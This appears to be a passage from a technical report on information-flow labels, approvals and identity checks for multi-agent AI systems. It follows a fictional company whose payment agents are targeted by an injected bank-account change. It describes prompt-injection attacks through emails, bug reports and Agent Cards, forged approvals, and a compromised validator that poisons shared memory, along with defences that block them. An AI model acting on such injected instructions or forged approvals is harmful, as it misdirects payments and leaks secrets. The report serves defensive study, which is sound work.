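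SafeFlow lets agents carry out reversible steps immediately but holds back outgoing messages, privileged commands and destructive changes until it has processed the whole workflow. It then applies fixed rules to the complete graph and allows a held action only if the assigned task needs it, the target is authorised and the graph contains no forbidden path, such as one from a password file to an outside address.

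In the purchasing example, this would stop Planner from sending the contract to the thief, even if a sub-agent had rewritten it first. It is less clear whether it would stop the payment, because none of the seven labels covers payments. An extended version with 14 labels adds financial transfers and holds them until there is evidence that the task requires the payment and that the account and amount are authorised. The company would need that version and would use the supplier register as the source of the evidence. The company would not get the bank's confirmation until SafeFlow released the payment, so a task that depended on the confirmation would need a second workflow.

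Dai and colleagues tested SafeFlow on 440 harmful tasks from four benchmarks. It reduced the share that succeeded from 69.3% to 12.7%, while three other defences left it between 27.5% and 45.7%. Agents completed about 91% of harmless tasks with SafeFlow and 95% without a defence. SafeFlow added an average of 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful workflow, though the workflows had only 3 to 10 steps.

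Carrying the labels from agent to agent turned out to matter as much as having enough of them.

| Version of SafeFlow | Harmful tasks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 labels | 22.1% | 88.7% |
| 7 labels, only 3 of which travel between agents | 22.8% | 88.7% |
| 7 labels, all of which travel | 12.7% | 90.6% |
| 14 labels | 8.9% | 91.5% |

When the researchers altered the harmful tasks to conceal evidence from SafeFlow, an average of 22.7% succeeded. This is far below the 85.9% that succeeded without a defence, but too high for SafeFlow to count as a guarantee.

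### Which of SafeFlow's judgements come from a model

In Fides, code can assign a label based on a fact such as "this came from outside email". SafeFlow's labels describe what a request or message means, so a language model has to help assign them.

| Judgement | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| What risks the user's request involves | a model, together with word patterns and information about the tools |
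| How to divide the request into tasks | a model |
| What the messages and tool results at each step amount to | a model |
| Which labels move along each link | fixed code |
| Which actions to hold back | fixed code |
| Whether to release a held action | fixed rules |

Dai and colleagues therefore call the system conditionally deterministic. Given the same records from the model, the code always makes the same decision, but the model may produce different records the next time. If the model misses a password in a file, the file gets no credential label, and the final rules may find no forbidden path to block. A tool that does not report its activity leaves a similar gap in the graph.

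The design limits the damage the model's mistakes can do. The model must choose from the fixed list of labels, and nothing it writes can remove a label or release an action. When the researchers put instructions aimed at SafeFlow's own model into retrieved text, the success rate of harmful tasks rose from 12.7% to at most 15.4%. The choice of model made only a modest difference, with average success rates between 8.0% and 12.7% across six models.

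Labels based on meaning can catch a harmful request from the user, which Fides cannot, because it assumes the user is trustworthy. Labels based on origin support a stronger guarantee, and they are more useful to the company at Payer, where the question is whether an outsider supplied the account number.

### Fides in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Fides became available to developers on 20 May 2026 as an experimental part of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) illustrates Fides with an agent that sorts bug reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. An attacker submits a report containing a hidden instruction for the agent to read a file of secrets and post its contents as a public comment.

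In the example, the developer lets the main model read the report, and the model follows the instructions in it. The framework allows the call to read the file, but the result has a private label, which then applies to the whole context. The tool for posting comments accepts only public information, so the framework blocks the comment. A separate setting stops the tool that changes files from running while untrusted text is in the context. Instead of blocking either action, the framework can request human approval.

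By default, the framework also hides untrusted results in variables and has a quarantined model process them. Developers can switch this off, as in the example, to save a second model call and let the main model work from the original text. They then depend entirely on the checks before each tool call.

The machine-parts company could label everything Reader returns as untrusted and set Payer's payment tool to refuse untrusted input. The thief's account number could not then reach the bank without an employee's approval. Every genuine invoice would also need approval, unless the company moved the account lookup and the comparison with the order into trusted code.

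The weakest part of this version is that it treats data a developer forgot to label as both trusted and public. Microsoft is considering the opposite default and has asked developers for their views. Until the default changes, a company using this version would have to check every tool that brings in outside text, including any that a later update adds.

Labels also have to be passed between separate programs. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a way to send them over the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets agents use tools on other servers. Each tool call and each result carries its labels in a metadata field, which older software can ignore. A server can publish the policy for each tool in the same way. GitHub's server can now label text from public repositories as public and untrusted, and text from private ones as private and trusted. Treating text from private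 repositories as trusted is convenient but risky, since an employee may have copied a stranger's text into one.

Microsoft has released a gateway that adds labels when a server does not supply them. Someone must still write a labelling function for each tool and write or choose a policy. An experimental version of GitHub's Copilot command-line agent keeps a label for its context, but so far it checks only some of GitHub's tools and does not support other servers.

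Labels that list permitted readers can also catch an honest mistake. In one of Microsoft's examples, Alex asks an agent to handle the unanswered emails in the inbox. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who may not see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. A reply that draws on both messages gets the label

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco into the first message, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out.

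## Changing a label: release, endorsement and approval

Labels accumulate as an agent works. Suppose Planner spends a morning in one continuous conversation under the low-water-mark policy. The company's own files list its rent, electricity bill and wages.

| Time | What Planner does | Its integrity level afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | orders the rent payment | company | Payer pays |
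| 9:10 | reads Reader's report on an emailed trade newsletter | outside | none |
| 9:20 | orders the electricity payment | outside | the software blocks it |
| 9:40 | orders the wages | outside | the software blocks them |

The newsletter has nothing to do with the electricity bill, but the software cannot rule out that it influenced the order to pay it. Every later payment fails the same check until someone restarts Planner. Security engineers call this label creep. It affects secrecy too, because once Planner has opened a contract, everything it writes counts as private. Fides hides outside text in variables, which postpones the problem until Planner has to open one.

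### Arranging agents to slow the spread

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (November 2026), Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated how far a company could avoid label creep by connecting its agents differently. They ran no language model. Each task in the simulation is a graph of tool calls, some of which need the results of others, and each call belongs to one agent. A few calls are sensitive. An agent that makes a sensitive call takes on a high secrecy label and passes it on with everything it sends. Any agents that relay its messages take on the label too, and nothing removes a label once an agent has it.

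The researchers measure the loss for a task τ on a network G as

L(τ, G) = (calls with a high label) / (all calls)

A call counts if it brings in sensitive data or if its agent already has the high label. Some of this loss comes from the task itself, so they subtract the loss on an ideal network, G_min, which directly links exactly those agents that must exchange results:

L_excess(τ, G) = L(τ, G) − L(τ, G_min)

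The main experiments used 1,000 random task graphs of 20 tool calls each, shared among five agents. The table shows the excess loss when four of the 20 calls were sensitive.

| Network | How the agents are linked | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Star | each to an extra orchestrator only | about 5 percentage points |
| Hierarchy | through two managers and a supervisor | about 4 points |
| Ring | each to two neighbours | about 3 points |
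| Mesh | each to every other | none |

Five percentage points is one extra call out of 20. The star does worst because its orchestrator forwards everyone's results, so one sensitive result labels everything the orchestrator forwards afterwards. Gregory and colleagues also tested five random networks. Across the nine fixed networks, the rank correlation between loss and density (the share of possible links that exist) was as strong as −0.96. Nine networks are too few for a precise estimate, but one would expect a negative correlation because direct links keep messages away from agents that don't need them.

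Adding agents also reduced the loss, because each has a separate context, but it creates more links to monitor. A mesh of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 links, so going from 5 agents to 20 raises the number from 10 to 190. A random network in which each possible link exists with probability 0.3 came close to the mesh's results with about 70% fewer links. Extra links also let an injected instruction reach more agents, an effect the simulation leaves out. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents lowered the loss on every network.

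The loss counts calls that labels put at risk, not calls a policy would block, and the labels mark only secrecy. Outside text would spread by the same rule, but the simulation did not test that. Even so, if four of 20 calls are sensitive, the loss is at least 20% on any network, and calls that depend on their results add to it. Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone cannot prevent the loss and that agents need a safe way to lower labels. The company's invoices come from outside and its payments depend on them, however its three agents are arranged.

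### Declassification and endorsement

Declassification deliberately lowers a secrecy label so that data may leave the company. For example, when Planner tells the supplier that it accepts 74 euros, the company declassifies one fact about its private price limit. Endorsement deliberately raises an integrity label so that the company may rely on the data. Clark and Wilson leave this step to certified procedures. The company endorses a new account number when an employee confirms it by phone.

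Both steps break noninterference on purpose, so a weaker guarantee has to take its place. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, illustrate the danger with a one-line program:

if x then y := declassify(z)

Here z is secret and y is public. An attacker who can change x controls whether anything is released, and one who can change z can choose what is released by having a different secret copied into it. If Planner sends a supplier whatever document an email requests, an attacker who writes that email controls both.

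### Robust declassification

Zdancewic and Myers proposed a condition against this in 2001. A program's declassification is robust if an attacker who interferes learns no more than one who only watches. Let view(s, a) be everything the attacker sees when the secret is s and the attacker does a. Then for any two secrets and any two attacks,

if view(s₁, a) = view(s₂, a), then view(s₁, a′) = view(s₂, a′)

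The definition ignores timing and programs that never finish.

To apply it to the thief, let s₁ and s₂ be two versions of the contract with different prices. Attack a is an email asking for the company's opening hours, and a′ is an email asking for a copy of the contract. The reply to a is the same for both versions. If Planner complies with a′, the reply differs between versions, so the release is not robust. The company can repair it by sending a document only when an employee has given an instruction to send that document.

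Myers and colleagues proved that a simple rule is enough for ordinary programs. A program may declassify only high-integrity data, and only at a point it reached without influence from untrusted data. A compiler can check this before the program runs. Kolluri and colleagues apply the same idea to agents by allowing a tool to send data out if the decision to call it came from a trusted context.

A release can be robust and still be unwise. A program that emailed every contract to every supplier each morning would be robust, because an attacker could not make it reveal more than it already does.

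The condition is also too strict for a negotiation. Suppose Planner's highest acceptable price is either 70 or 80 euros. If the supplier's agent asks for 100, Planner refuses in both cases, but if it asks for 75, Planner accepts only if the limit is 80. The supplier's choice of offer therefore determines what it learns, so honest bargaining violates the condition. Myers and colleagues relax the condition by letting the program endorse certain untrusted inputs, which can then have a limited influence on what it releases. *Decentralized Robustness*, by Chong and Myers, extends robustness from a single attacker to parties who distrust one another, which is closer to the position of a buyer and a supplier.

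### Nonmalleable information flow

Endorsement creates a new way to cheat. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) describes a sealed-bid auction in which Bob cannot read Alice's bid but can submit "Alice's bid plus one". If the auctioneer endorses the result as Bob's own bid, Bob always wins by the smallest possible margin.

A language model makes this trick easy. Suppose two suppliers send Planner confidential quotes. The first quotes 74 euros. The second writes, "Our price is one euro below the lowest other quote". Planner records its price as 73 euros, and the second supplier wins the order without seeing its competitor's price.

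Cecchetti and colleagues would forbid this with a condition called transparent endorsement, under which a program may endorse only information that its author could have read. Let record(s, a) be the trusted data that results from secret s and attack a. Then

if record(s₁, a₁) = record(s₁, a₂), then record(s₂, a₁) = record(s₂, a₂)

In the example, the secret is the first supplier's quote. Attack a₁ is the message "73 euros", and attack a₂ is the message "one euro below the lowest other quote". If the first quote is 74, both attacks produce a record of 73. If the first quote is 70, a₁ produces 73 and a₂ produces 69, so the endorsement breaks the condition.

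Nonmalleable information flow requires robust declassification and transparent endorsement together, at every step where a label changes. Data that the program has already properly released or endorsed may influence later steps, but other secret or untrusted data may not. With RD and TE standing for the step-by-step versions of the two conditions,

NMIF = RD ∩ TE

The full definitions exclude some inputs that would make the comparison meaningless, such as an attack that gives the program two identical choices, so that its decision reveals nothing to the attacker. Finding a violation takes four runs, one for each combination of two secrets and two attacks, while finding a violation of noninterference takes only two.

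Cecchetti and colleagues prove that data that is both secret and untrusted can never influence anything public or trusted. Planner's context is both secret and untrusted once it holds a private file and an outside email, and from then on the company may neither release nor endorse anything Planner writes.

Doing the steps in the right order can avoid this. The researchers' secure password checker endorses the guess first, while its author could still read it, then compares it with the password and releases only yes or no. The company could handle quotes the same way. Ordinary code would take the price from the supplier's message, endorse it before combining it with any private data, compare it with the limit, and release the answer. The condition doesn't restrict how often a program may answer, so the company would have to cap the number of offers separately to stop the supplier's agent from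 narrowing down the limit.

These proofs apply to programs in a small language whose compiler checks every change of label. For agents, the conditions can govern only the code that surrounds the model and changes labels.

### Passing on only the labels that mattered

Another approach is to avoid raising a label unnecessarily. In the morning's work, the electricity payment did not depend on the newsletter, and an order written without the newsletter could have kept its company label.

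Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, automate this. Their system first lets the model write an answer y to a prompt x with all the documents C. For a less restrictive label L′, it then keeps only C′, the documents that L′ permits, and checks whether

U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C′) ≤ λ

U measures how well the model predicts the original answer from the given documents, and λ is the largest drop in U that the designer will tolerate. If the drop is no larger than λ, the system discards the excluded documents, has the model write a new answer from C′, and gives that answer the label L′.

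The method is safe because it rewrites the answer. Even if the test is wrong or an attacker misleads it, the new answer never draws on the text of a discarded document. The thief gains nothing, because the new account number appears only in the email. Planner cannot produce the number without the email, and if it uses the email, the order keeps its outside label.

The researchers tested 20 conversations with an agent in which a better label was possible. Their method found it in 17 cases with a small Llama 2 model and in 19 with a larger one. Asking the model which documents it had used worked in 9 cases with the small model and 16 with the larger one. On questions about pairs of news articles, the method improved about 57% of the improvable labels with the small model and 39% with the large one. These models date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence of how well the method works with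 current models.

The method needs extra model calls, and the number grows with the variety of labels. An attacker can also add distracting documents that prevent any improvement, so label creep returns. If a trusted document repeats an untrusted claim, the claim becomes trusted. Siddiqui and colleagues present this as a convenient form of endorsement, as when an IT administrator confirms advice from a website. But the method would also endorse text that an employee has pasted in from a stranger's email.

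### Asking the user only when a check fails

When the next action depends on outside text, filtering cannot improve the label. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets the user decide those cases. Before each step, a screener picks out the parts of the conversation that the agent needs. The screener is either a second language model or a small classifier that uses a model's attention scores, which measure how strongly each part of the text affects the output. The software combines the labels of the selected parts and hides any text whose label is more restrictive than the combined one. If the resulting tool call satisfies the policy, it runs; otherwise, the software asks the user.

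For the electricity bill, the screener would leave out the newsletter, and Payer would pay without asking. A payment to the thief's account would need the email, so the software would ask first. If the screener wrongly left out the email, Planner could not see the new number. A screening error can therefore cause a needless question or leave the agent without information it needs, but it cannot let hidden text influence the action.

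On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its policy. The agent completed 1–3% fewer tasks under attack than without a defence, and 7–10% fewer when there was no attack. Completion fell most in the Slack messaging tasks, to 22–33%, because many of them required the agent to act on text from a website. Zhong and colleagues did not simulate the user, so the software skipped every call that it would have asked the user to approve. The agent would have completed more tasks with a user who approved the legitimate calls. In the banking tasks, the cost and running time roughly doubled.

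In a separate test with 37 tasks involving private data, an agent that always asked for permission did so needlessly in 30% of cases. RTBAS reduced this to 8% with the language model as screener and 16% with the classifier. However, in about 11% of cases it carried on without private data that it should have asked permission to use.

### Planning so that fewer approvals are needed

RTBAS decides when to ask the user. Prudentia, the version of Fides by Kolluri and colleagues, also plans its work to ask less often. It can ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action that depends on it. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once, and the agent then does all ten without ten separate approvals. If nothing consequential will follow, Prudentia can read the email without asking and accept the lower label.

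The researchers counted the approvals agents needed across all the AgentDojo tasks they completed. The table gives the averages for o3-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025.

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when a label check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| Fides | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

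Prudentia's advantage over Fides was larger with another model, o4-mini, which needed 19.2 approvals under Prudentia and 36.8 under Fides. With unlimited approvals, o4-mini completed slightly fewer tasks under Prudentia, 73.2% against 75.7%. Prudentia needed no approvals in WASP, a test with simulated websites, but the tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read what strangers had written.

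Endorsing data once saves time because it lets one decision cover more actions. But if a user endorses a list of ten jobs without noticing that it contains an eleventh, the agent will do that one too. When an email asks for a change of bank details, the company should therefore endorse only the confirmed account number, not the whole message.

Kolluri and colleagues left out declassification. Whether private information should go out depends on the recipient and the occasion, so they prefer that a person approve each message. That suits a company that rarely sends out contracts, but it would be slow in a long negotiation, where every answer would need approval.

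### A forged approval

If a person's approval can change a label, an attacker will try to fake that approval. Safin, Zisad and colleagues tested this on four agents in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (September 2026). A Supervisor passes on the task, a Researcher fetches information, a Validator decides whether the action is acceptable, and an Executor carries it out on a database. The test used 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe.

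In one attack, a retrieved document contained a claim that someone had already approved the action. In the other, which the researchers call memory poisoning, a compromised routine replaced the Validator and wrote a false approval into the agents' shared state. The defence was an authorisation layer in front of the Executor that required a signed token, valid once and for one task, and checked the action against a separate policy.

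To distinguish a fooled reviewer from a harmful action, Safin and colleagues introduced the Judgment Bypass Rate:

JBR = N_b / N_a

N_a is the number of attacked trials with an unsafe task, and N_b is the number of those in which the attack bypassed the Validator's genuine review.

| Attack | Authorisation layer | Unsafe tasks carried out | Legitimate tasks blocked | JBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged approval in a document | off | 0% | 59.3% | 0% |
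| Forged approval in a document | on | 0% | 49.1% | 0% |
| False approval from a compromised Validator | off | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| False approval from a compromised Validator | on | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The forged document never led to an unsafe action, even without the defence, but the Validator treated its claim as suspicious and so blocked about half of the legitimate tasks. The difference between 59% and 49% is probably chance, since the authorisation layer cannot make the Validator approve anything. A filter that removed such claims before they reached the Validator cut wrongly blocked tasks to 7.4%. The JBR then rose to 4.2%, but the authorisation layer still stopped every unsafe action. The forgery was crude, and the researchers warn that a more plausible one might succeed.

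An approval that arrives as text in a document is useless even to a careful reviewer, because anyone could have written it. The reviewer should give it no weight, but the tests show that its mere presence can still disrupt honest work.

The experiment with a compromised Validator is stronger evidence for a separate path. The Executor carried out all the unsafe tasks when it relied on the Validator's review and none when it checked for itself. The Validator's JBR of 100% follows from the design of the attack, which replaces the review.

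The researchers also tested the two parts of the defence separately, in a single run of the 60 tasks, against an attacker who had stolen the signing key. The policy check alone stopped all the attacks, but the token alone stopped none because the attacker could sign valid tokens. In the main tests, the policy came from the same labels that the researchers used to score the results, so the perfect score shows only that the software enforced the policy. A second policy, written by hand without those labels, did equally well, although the same team wrote it.

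A signature proves who sent an approval but doesn't show that the action is permissible. Signatures are still useful against attackers who don't have the key, though this experiment did not measure how useful. At the machine-parts company, an approval should go from an employee's own login straight to the payment software, name one account and one amount, and expire after use. No agent should hold the key. The words "Finance has approved this" in Planner's prompt should have no effect. The payment software should also keep its own check against the supplier register.

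### Approval fatigue

A genuine approval protects the company only if the employee has looked at the request. Zhong and colleagues warn that people who face constant prompts may approve them without thinking or give up on the system. Kolluri and colleagues make the same argument and cite earlier studies of how people react to repeated warnings. Neither group tested this on people who supervise agents. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly warns that reviewers get worse as data arrives more often, but its warning is about reviewing the content of files.

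Both groups measured how many questions agents ask and how many are unnecessary, and both found large reductions in questions. But Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve every call a legitimate task needed and stop every injected call. Their agents' perfect record on AgentDojo depends on that assumption as well as on the label checks. If the person approved everything, the agent that asks most often would be no safer than one with no defence.

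A made-up example shows how much attention could matter. Suppose an employee who gets five requests a day spots 95% of the fraudulent ones, while one who gets fifty spots only 60%. If ten fraudulent requests arrive in a year, the first employee misses one every two years and the second misses four a year. Nobody has measured these rates for agents, so a company would have to measure its own, perhaps by mixing harmless test requests in with the real ones.

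The wording of a request matters too. In Prudentia, fixed code decides when to ask, so an attacker cannot suppress a question, but the attacker's text might still appear in it. Kolluri and colleagues leave the screen's design to future work and suggest showing labels and the data's origin, which an attacker cannot alter. For the thief's email, ordinary code could show the account number on file, the proposed one, and the words "source: outside email", without Planner's explanation of why the change seems reasonable. The employee would then have good reason to check the change by phone.

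## Agents with different owners: identity and declared labels

The machine-parts company can attach labels and require approvals inside its own systems, but not inside the supplier's. The company sees only the messages the supplier's agent sends, and has to decide how much to rely on each one.

### Four questions about one message

Suppose the thief now emails the supplier instead of the company. Posing as the supplier's finance office, the thief asks the supplier's agent to include a new account number in every quote. The agent follows this injected instruction, and the supplier's software signs the quote like any other message. The company then receives a genuine quote containing the thief's account number.

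To sign a message m, the software computes a short value σ from m and a private key that only the supplier holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then run the check

verify(public key, m, σ)

which succeeds only if someone with the private key signed exactly m. The company has four questions about the quote, and this check answers two of them.

| Question | What can answer it | Answer for this quote |
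|---|---|---|
| Who sent it? | the signature | the supplier's agent |
| Did anyone alter it on the way? | the signature | no |
| May the sender ask for this? | the company's own rules | it may offer a price, but not change the supplier register |
| Is the content safe to act on? | other evidence, such as a phone call | the price perhaps, the account number no |

As with Reader's signed reports, the signature is genuine even though the account number came from the thief.

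### Signed descriptions of agents

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for messages between agents that may have different owners. It reached version 1.0.0 in March 2026 and 1.0.1 in May, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a guide from AGNTCY, a project that builds open identity software for agents. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents cooperate without seeing each other's internal state, memory or tools. That protects the supplier's secrets, but it also prevents the company from looking up what the supplier's agent read before it wrote the quote.

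Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes its identity, skills, network address and accepted login methods. The owner can sign the card, first converting it to a fixed form because two programs may write the same card with its fields in a different order. The client converts the card it receives to the same form and then checks the signature. According to the documentation for AG2, a toolkit for building agents, the signature still works after a client has stored the card or a registry has passed it on, whereas ordinary connection security covers only the connection.

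*A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that cards may carry a signature and that clients should verify it if present. A thief could therefore avoid this check by omitting the signature, unless the company refuses unsigned cards.

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes two attacks that security researchers have found. In shadowing, the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the network address, so the client sends its work to the attacker. In context poisoning, the attacker injects an instruction into the card's descriptions or sample prompts, which the client's model then reads.

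The company can detect the altered copy by checking the signature if it already knows the supplier's key. A client that accepts whatever key a card points to would also accept a thief's card signed with the thief's own key. Ghumare therefore separates checking the signature from deciding whether to trust the organisation behind the key. Context poisoning can succeed even when the key is known, because the card's real owner may have signed text that contains an injected instruction.

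AGNTCY puts the card inside a signed credential called an Agent Badge and can derive the agent's identity from the login provider its organisation already uses. A partner can verify the badge without having dealt with the agent before. AGNTCY includes the same caveat as Ghumare, that a valid badge shows where the agent's description came from, but whether to trust the badge's issuer is a separate decision.

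### What the sender may ask for

A2A requires each agent to check the caller's permissions on every operation, but leaves the rules to the agent's owner. An agent's card can list the permissions each skill needs, but a request has no field that names the skill. AGNTCY points out that the receiving agent has to infer the skill from the text. Software at the boundary therefore has no stated skill to check against its rules, and would be unable to distinguish a quote from a request to change bank details.

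AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the caller declares the intended action and the data it affects. The declaration can only narrow what the caller is already allowed to do. If the supplier's agent declares "submit a quote", the company can reject anything else it finds in the message. The agent can't gain the right to change bank details by declaring "change bank details". The company still has to compare the declaration with the message's text, which requires a model unless fixed fields have replaced the text. As of August 2026, nobody had registered such an extension.

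An agent may also discover halfway through a task that it lacks a permission. Version 1.0 of A2A lets it pause and explain what it needs. If another agent gave it the task, that agent can pause too and pass the request up the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. Ghumare advises sending any credential back through a separate channel, because every agent in the chain could read a credential sent in the messages.

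The pause grants no permission, and a credential obtained during it does not automatically cover later messages in the same task. A2A does not define what the credential allows, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. An employee who approves one delivery change could therefore give the agent broader access than intended, depending on how the company's software interprets the approval.

AGNTCY distinguishes standing authority, which an agent has whatever it is working on, from authority for a single task. Its current software handles the first kind. Administrators list the tools an agent may call and mark those that need human approval, and the software checks the list at every call. For the second kind, AGNTCY proposes a signed record that names the agent, the task, the permitted action and its target, and that expires quickly. If P₀ is what a person allowed and Pₙ is what the nth agent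 in the chain may do, then

Pₙ ⊆ … ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀

so no agent can pass on more authority than it received. Cai and colleagues proposed the same limit for sub-agents. AGNTCY does not issue these records yet. They would stop an injected agent from acting outside its task, but a false account number inside a permitted quote would still get through.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools. It bases its permissions on OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user with limited rights and without the user's password. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, MCP's latest release ties credentials to the server that should receive them, which prevents a class of attacks that make a client confuse one login server with another.

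AGNTCY adds that the revision of 28 July 2026 recommends a simpler way to identify clients that have not registered in advance. The client gives a web address that its owner controls, and the other side reads the client's public keys there. Without this, someone has to register each agent with each partner, so three agents and twenty suppliers would need 60 registrations.

### Labels that travel with the data

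The company cannot tell from any of these checks where the account number in the quote came from. The supplier's agent could label each part of its answer with its source.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) already has labels for tools. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) describes four, which indicate whether a tool only reads data, whether it can destroy data, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool reaches outside its local environment. MCP calls these labels hints and requires clients to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server, because a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. A tool without labels counts as risky on all four points.

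SEP-1913, a proposal from developers at GitHub and OpenAI, would also label the data that tools return. According to an article on the programming site DEV Community, its fields include the data's sensitivity (low, medium or high), whether the data is private, whether it shows signs of malicious activity, and where it came from.

The labels accumulate as an agent works. Sensitivity may rise but never falls, a "yes" in any yes-or-no field stays a "yes", and the list of sources only grows. If s, h and A are the session's sensitivity, one of its yes-or-no fields and its list of sources, and s′, h′ and A′ are those of a new result, the session's labels become

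max(s, s′), h or h′, A ∪ A′

This is Denning's join applied to a whole session, so it leads to label creep. Once Planner has read a private contract, a policy against sending private data to tools that reach outside would stop it from answering the supplier.

SEP-1913 is not yet part of the Model Context Protocol standard. It was one of five open proposals for new labels in March 2026, and the project still listed it as a draft in July. The developers have not settled basic questions, such as whether labels belong on results as well as on tools.

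GitHub's MCP server has its own label format. pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), which documents a version from May, describes two fields. Integrity is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and confidentiality is a list whose only predefined entry is "public". The list could also name permitted readers, as Fides does. The package only defines the labels, and a separate service enforces them. The latest version of the module no longer includes this package, so the format may have changed.

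### Labels the receiver can rely on

Under SEP-1913, the server that returns data also labels it, so the labels can be wrong, either deliberately or by accident. For example, if the supplier's software mistook the thief's email for internal mail, it would label the account number as trusted.

Some declared labels are safe to accept even from a stranger. If the supplier marks a quote as confidential or untrusted, the company can add that restriction at little risk, although too many restrictions would delay its work. The danger comes from labels that remove a restriction. The company can therefore set a lowest secrecy level and a highest integrity level for each sender and calculate

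S = max(S_declared, S_lowest)

I = min(I_declared, I_highest)

For the supplier, I_highest is "outside", so nothing the supplier's agent declares can cause its account number to be treated as company data. AGNTCY's rule that a declaration may only narrow a caller's powers follows the same principle.

A receiver can also ignore declared labels and assign its own. Source code from Mozilla keeps flags for private data and untrusted input, and a later tool call cannot clear a flag that an earlier one raised. When a model requests several tool calls at once, the same flags apply to all of them, so the order in which the calls finish does not change what each may do. The disadvantage is that the company would treat a price from the supplier's own catalogue and a sentence copied from a stranger's website as equally untrusted.

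### A gateway that enforces the receiver's policy

Labels have no effect unless software checks them at every route by which data can leave. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe how credentials can leak without any attack when an agent connects to several servers. An agent with permission to read from one server and write to another can copy a password between them while doing what its user asked.

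*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) proposes a gateway called SAMOS that receives every tool call before it reaches a server. The tool's developer or the company's administrator marks the sources each tool reads from and the destinations it writes to as confidential or non-confidential. SAMOS keeps a running label for the session and compares it with the next tool's marks. The administrator can override the marks that came with a tool.

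Ntousakis applies SAMOS to a known attack on GitHub's server that resembles Microsoft's example for Fides. In this attack, a malicious bug report contains instructions for an agent to read all the project owner's repositories and add what it finds to a public file. The session takes on the public label when the agent opens the report. SAMOS then blocks the agent when it tries to read a private repository, before it has any private data to leak.

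That rule would also block legitimate work. If Planner read a public web page, it could no longer open a contract in the same session, even if it had no way to send the contract out. SAMOS also does not handle tools that read both public and private files well, because one fixed mark cannot describe both. Ntousakis suggests either splitting such a tool in two or having it report a label with each result. The second option again requires trusting the tool, and the design assumes that tools behave correctly. The evidence is a single case study, and sessions shared by several agents are left to future work.

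### Admission by signed document

Another way to avoid relying on a server's word is to have someone the company trusts vouch for it. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, presents mcp-attested, a component of an agent gateway from the company Enclawed. Before an agent first uses a server, the gateway fetches a small signed document from a fixed address on that server. The document names the server, its publisher, its sensitivity level and the key that signed it. The gateway then works through these checks:

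1. The document describes an MCP server and has a signature.
2. The signing key is on the company's own list and has not expired.
3. That key has permission to vouch for the stated level.
4. The signature matches the document.
5. The server's level is at least as high as the level the connection requires.
6. If the document lists permitted network addresses, the server is at one of them.

The default scheme has six levels, starting with public, internal and confidential. The fifth check applies Bell and LaPadula's "no write-down" rule to a whole connection. If a signer has cleared the supplier's server for internal data, Planner could use that server for a delivery schedule but not for a confidential contract.

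The company keeps a closed list of approved tools for each admitted server, and the gateway refuses any other tool before sending anything over the network. If the company had approved only tools for searching mail and drafting replies, a prompt injection could not make an agent delete a mailbox. The gateway records each decision in a log where later deletions would be detectable. A failed check blocks the connection in the strict edition but only produces a warning in the open edition.

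Metere had a language model generate 27,025 different disguised tool names and 14,378 forged documents, and the gateway rejected all of them. The large counts add little evidence of security, because the gateway accepts a tool name only if it exactly matches one on the list, and the model had no private key with which to sign a document. A much smaller set of hostile inputs exposed a flaw, which led Metere to add the check on network addresses.

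Whoever writes the document can still leave that check out. If the document lists no addresses, anyone can copy it and serve it from another computer. The company's own register of servers limits this risk, since the gateway will not call tools on unregistered servers.

If all the checks succeed, a signer the company chose has vouched for the document up to the stated level, and nobody has altered it since. The checks do not prove that the server keeps data secret or that its answers are free of injected instructions. Metere leaves content inspection and misconduct within the permitted tools to other components. The level also covers only secrecy, so the server's results need a separate integrity label. A server cleared for highly confidential contracts may still return text written by a stranger.

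The guarantee also weakens over time. A server can pass the checks and later change what one of its tools does. Individual documents cannot expire, although signing keys can, and a compromised key cannot be withdrawn online. Metere suggests a separate monitor that compares each tool's description with the one it had when the gateway first admitted the server.

Metere built the system to connect an agent to Google's Gmail server, but that server does not publish such a document. Enclawed therefore approves the server through a signed configuration file on the company's side, so here too the receiver assigns the label. If outside bodies began signing these documents, the documents' value would depend on what the signer had tested, as it does when a government approves a connection between networks.

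### Seven problems between owners

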